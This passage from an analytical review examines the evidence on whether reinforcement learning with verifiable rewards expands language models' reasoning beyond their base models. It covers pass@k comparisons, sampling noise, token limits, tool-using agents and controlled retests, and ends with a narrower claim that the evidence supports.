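Other results in the paper contradict its statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on 821 competition problems. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. With 256 attempts (k = 256), the base model solved 69.1%, while three of the trained models solved slightly more and three slightly less. On another benchmark, MATH-500, all six trained models beat the base model at k = 256, by up to 1.2 points. These results fit a weaker claim, that the training adds little at large k.

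The loss was clearer with longer training. As the team extended one run from 150 to 450 steps, its score with 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. But the paper reports one number per algorithm, with no spread across training seeds.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning. The team found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, but they made this comparison on only two AIME problems.

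On the project page for their paper, Yue and colleagues deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base, and they don't rule out a different result with larger models and more data. But the same page presents the base model's ability as an upper bound. A reader can't tell which of these claims a counterexample would refute.

### Why the claim needs a finite number of attempts

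Pass@k can only rise as k grows, so the result depends on how many attempts are allowed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems for which pass@k stays above zero as k goes to infinity. Under this definition, training expands a model's capability if it adds a problem to the set.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last step of a language model's calculation gives every token some probability, so every answer within the length limit has some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, the base model and the trained model would both solve every problem that has a correct answer within that limit. No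 training could then expand the boundary, even if the base model had random weights.

In practice, researchers often block improbable tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which made some answers impossible. But which answers are impossible then depends on both the cutoff and what the model has learned.

Yue and colleagues were aware of the problem, and their project page gives a rough formula for the chance of typing a correct answer at random. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and an answer of 200 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 10⁸⁹⁵. They argue that the size of the probability matters, because training might find an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts but almost certainly would not find one that it gives once in 10 billion.

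This is a good argument for fixing a budget, but the choice of budget can reverse the conclusion. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that the model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, solved four AIME problems that its base model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the base model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Training therefore added four solvable problems at a budget of 64 attempts, but none at a budget of 5,120.

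Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how better execution of old skills can look like a new ability. Errors compound over a long task, so raising a model's success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises its success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 17%. They trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on single operations predicted success on the chains, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

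They treat a problem as beyond a model's ability if the model fails it 128 times, so they call the improvement a new capability. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 95% chance in about 1,230. Yue and colleagues could describe the same improvement as more efficient sampling, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the result.

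A testable version of the claim would be that, with a stated number of attempts, token limit and sampling method, the trained model solves no more problems than its base model.

### Longer training

One objection was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. Liu and colleagues therefore built ProRL, a method for much longer training that includes measures to keep the model exploring. They reported that it produced new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss at large k.

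Wu and colleagues tested two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model against its base, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem on most tasks. Across 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model missed, while the base model solved 175 that the second version missed. Luck in sampling adds to both counts, but it would add about equally if the models were equally able, so a split of 48 to 175 is strong evidence of a net loss for this model.

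The results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other types of puzzle, the first ProRL version stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown. Those three results are evidence against a claim that training never helps with many attempts, though the base model might still catch up with more.

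### Requiring correct reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected that base models benefit from such luck. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found.

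The team then counted an answer only if a second language model also judged the reasoning correct. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model now led at every k up to 1,024. On Minerva it still showed no improvement, possibly because its training had covered only maths problems with whole-number answers.

The judge may have made mistakes. If it accepted too much bad reasoning, that would mostly have helped the model that guessed more, so the trained model's real lead would be larger than measured. If it rejected valid reasoning written in the base model's style, the measured lead would be too large. Wen and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility by reading cases where a model had some right answers but the judge accepted none of them. Their result also doesn't directly contradict the hand check by Yue and colleagues, which covered a smaller model. But Wen and colleagues' result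 rests on two competitions with 30 problems each.

Their results on code are harder to dismiss, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its base on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The trained model stayed ahead on most of them with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other coding models, so the answer for code seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

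### Letting the model use tools

Zhai and colleagues studied an agent that can search for information before it answers. They varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt, because for some questions the agent needs the result of one search to know what to search for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it first has to find the director's name.

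Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions and tested with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that needed searches in sequence, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. The agent gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that the base model had solved. On 100 questions that needed two separate searches, it also gained five and lost one.

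For comparison, the team tested 100 maths problems with no search tool, a subject that the training had left out. The trained agent gained three and lost three, which suggests how many questions change sides by chance. If each changed question were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Combining both search categories gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training helped with search questions at a budget of 64. Neither result measures the limit in the paper's definition, because a problem that the base model failed 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%.

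### Problems that the base model failed 256 times

In June 2026, Yuan, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a total such as pass@256 can hide gains, because it falls if a trained model learns to solve some new problems but forgets a larger number of old ones.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and tracked its results on 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once. The team concluded that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve.

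That conclusion doesn't follow from the count alone. Zero successes in 256 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. A base model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it does, it still has a 54% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256 attempts. When problems are chosen because the base model failed them, some will therefore look newly solvable even if training changed nothing.

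The team did consider sampling noise. If training did not change a problem's success rate, each correct answer is equally likely to come from the base model or the trained model. A single correct answer then has a 50% chance of coming from the trained model, and five have about a 3% chance of all coming from it. Of the 70 problems, 43 had just one correct answer, and only 3 had five or more.

Even those three are uncertain, because the team looked at so many problems. If training left the success rates on 100 problems unchanged, and each problem had five correct answers across the two models combined, all five would come from the trained model by chance on about three of the problems.

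The team did not report resampling the base model on the 265 problems, which would have been a more direct check, but its other results allow a rough estimate. On the same three benchmarks, under scoring that counts somewhat more problems as solved, doubling the base model's attempts from 128 to 256 added about 38 problems. If another doubling added as many, the base model would solve about 38 new problems in a second set of 256 attempts. That is roughly half of the 70 that the trained model solved early in training. By the end of training, it still solved only 38 of the 265, so resampling alone could account for all or nearly all of them.

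The losses are better supported. By the end of training, the model failed 152 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 it had solved at least five times.

The team also tried to prevent the losses by concentrating training on problems that the model rarely solved. When a model solves a problem in one of eight practice attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost always include a correct answer. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. The resulting model matched or beat the base at k = 256 on all four benchmarks, with gains of 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 10 points. The 10-point gain amounts to three AIME problems. The team ran each training method only once, so these results don't establish an expansion either.

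### Why training might lose solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) proposed that a model loses rare solutions during training because it seldom samples them. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a small group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If every answer in a group is wrong, the problem provides almost no signal. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, practice on easier problems makes the model more confident in general, and the rare solution may disappear before the algorithm has rewarded it.

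Zhou tested the idea by keeping the model close to its base on problems that the base had failed in eight attempts. With 256 attempts, the modified method solved 73.0% of the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. Across three training seeds chosen in advance, the 95% interval for the difference between ordinary GRPO and the base runs from −2.4 to 0.8 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training reduced the score. The modified method led the base by almost 4 points, and the lead appeared in all three seeds. If this result holds up, a variant of RLVR can beat its base at k = 256.

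Two features of the paper need an explanation first. Its eight scores for the base model and the first GRPO seed, at 1 and 256 attempts on both benchmarks, match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal. The two papers describe different training setups, so it is unclear whether Zhou's measurements are independent. The paper also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems of all kinds, so the two counts can't come from the same set.

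Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found a pattern that Zhou's explanation only partly fits. A base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. At the base model's success rate, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer, so a lack of correct examples probably doesn't explain the loss. On average, training improved performance on hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

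### Retests with better controls

Chen Yang also asked whether the reported crossings were larger than chance would produce. The scores at different values of k come from the same set of answers, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Chen Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one, after correcting for the comparisons made at every k.

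None of nine public models passed this test after a correction for testing several models. Much of Yue and colleagues' original evidence came from four of the nine. But half of the retest's problems came from MATH-500, where base models already solve nearly everything with enough attempts, so a loss would be hard to detect. The retest also left out Minerva. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of Minerva's problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so the 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even among about two dozen comparisons.

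Token limits can also distort the comparison. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the answers from ProRL's base model but only 2.0% of ProRL's, which makes training look better than it is. Chen Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in one of the models' training data, and fixed the analysis before sampling. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL, then fell behind their base by a small but significant margin, starting somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

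The strongest evidence of a loss comes from new training runs of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Chen Yang trained four versions with different GRPO settings and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, so the test could detect a gain.

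In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) ran the kind of check that the June study lacked. Yang compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models, using eight attempts per problem. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that their base models did not. Only about five of these cases (3.5%) held up after Yang resampled the answers or read them. A model that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31%, so it isn't surprising that most of the apparent gains disappeared.

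Shan Yang also split each model's improvement with one attempt into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. To allow for luck, Yang subtracted from the last part the base model's equivalent gain on problems that the trained model had failed. The result was at most 2.1 points on each of the four physics and maths sets. For the second version of ProRL, the whole improvement on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing within the limit.

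### How the claim stands

The table judges the claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model's reasoning bounded by its base.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | Unmet | The original claim fixes no number of attempts, and with unlimited attempts it is true of any model |
| Registration | Unmet | Yue and colleagues mention no registered plan, though Chen Yang fixed the analysis in advance for one later test |
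| Sensitivity | Met | Models trained on example solutions scored above their base, so the test can detect a gain |
| Independent training seeds | Unmet | The original study reports one result per algorithm, and Zhou's three seeds may not be independent of it |
| Effort | Met for standard methods on maths | Researchers tried six algorithms and much longer training, but some recipes did better on code and puzzles |
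| Levelling off | Unmet | Scores at k = 256 were still falling when the original team stopped training |
| Replication | Met for some models on maths | Several teams found that base models catch up or overtake, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss |
| Larger models | Unknown | None of these studies tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters |

The evidence supports a narrower claim:

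> For open models with up to 32 billion parameters, standard RLVR on maths mainly makes a model more reliable at problems that its base model can already solve within a few hundred attempts. When each model gets several hundred attempts per problem and only final answers count, the trained model solves about as many problems as the base model, or fewer.

This version of the claim leaves out code, puzzles, tool use and methods designed to protect rare solutions, because some trained models in those cases beat their base models at every number of attempts tested. The claim is well supported but not yet defended. A team could test it by preregistering a number of attempts and an equivalence margin, training with enough seeds, and sampling the base model twice to measure how many problems become "newly solvable" by chance.
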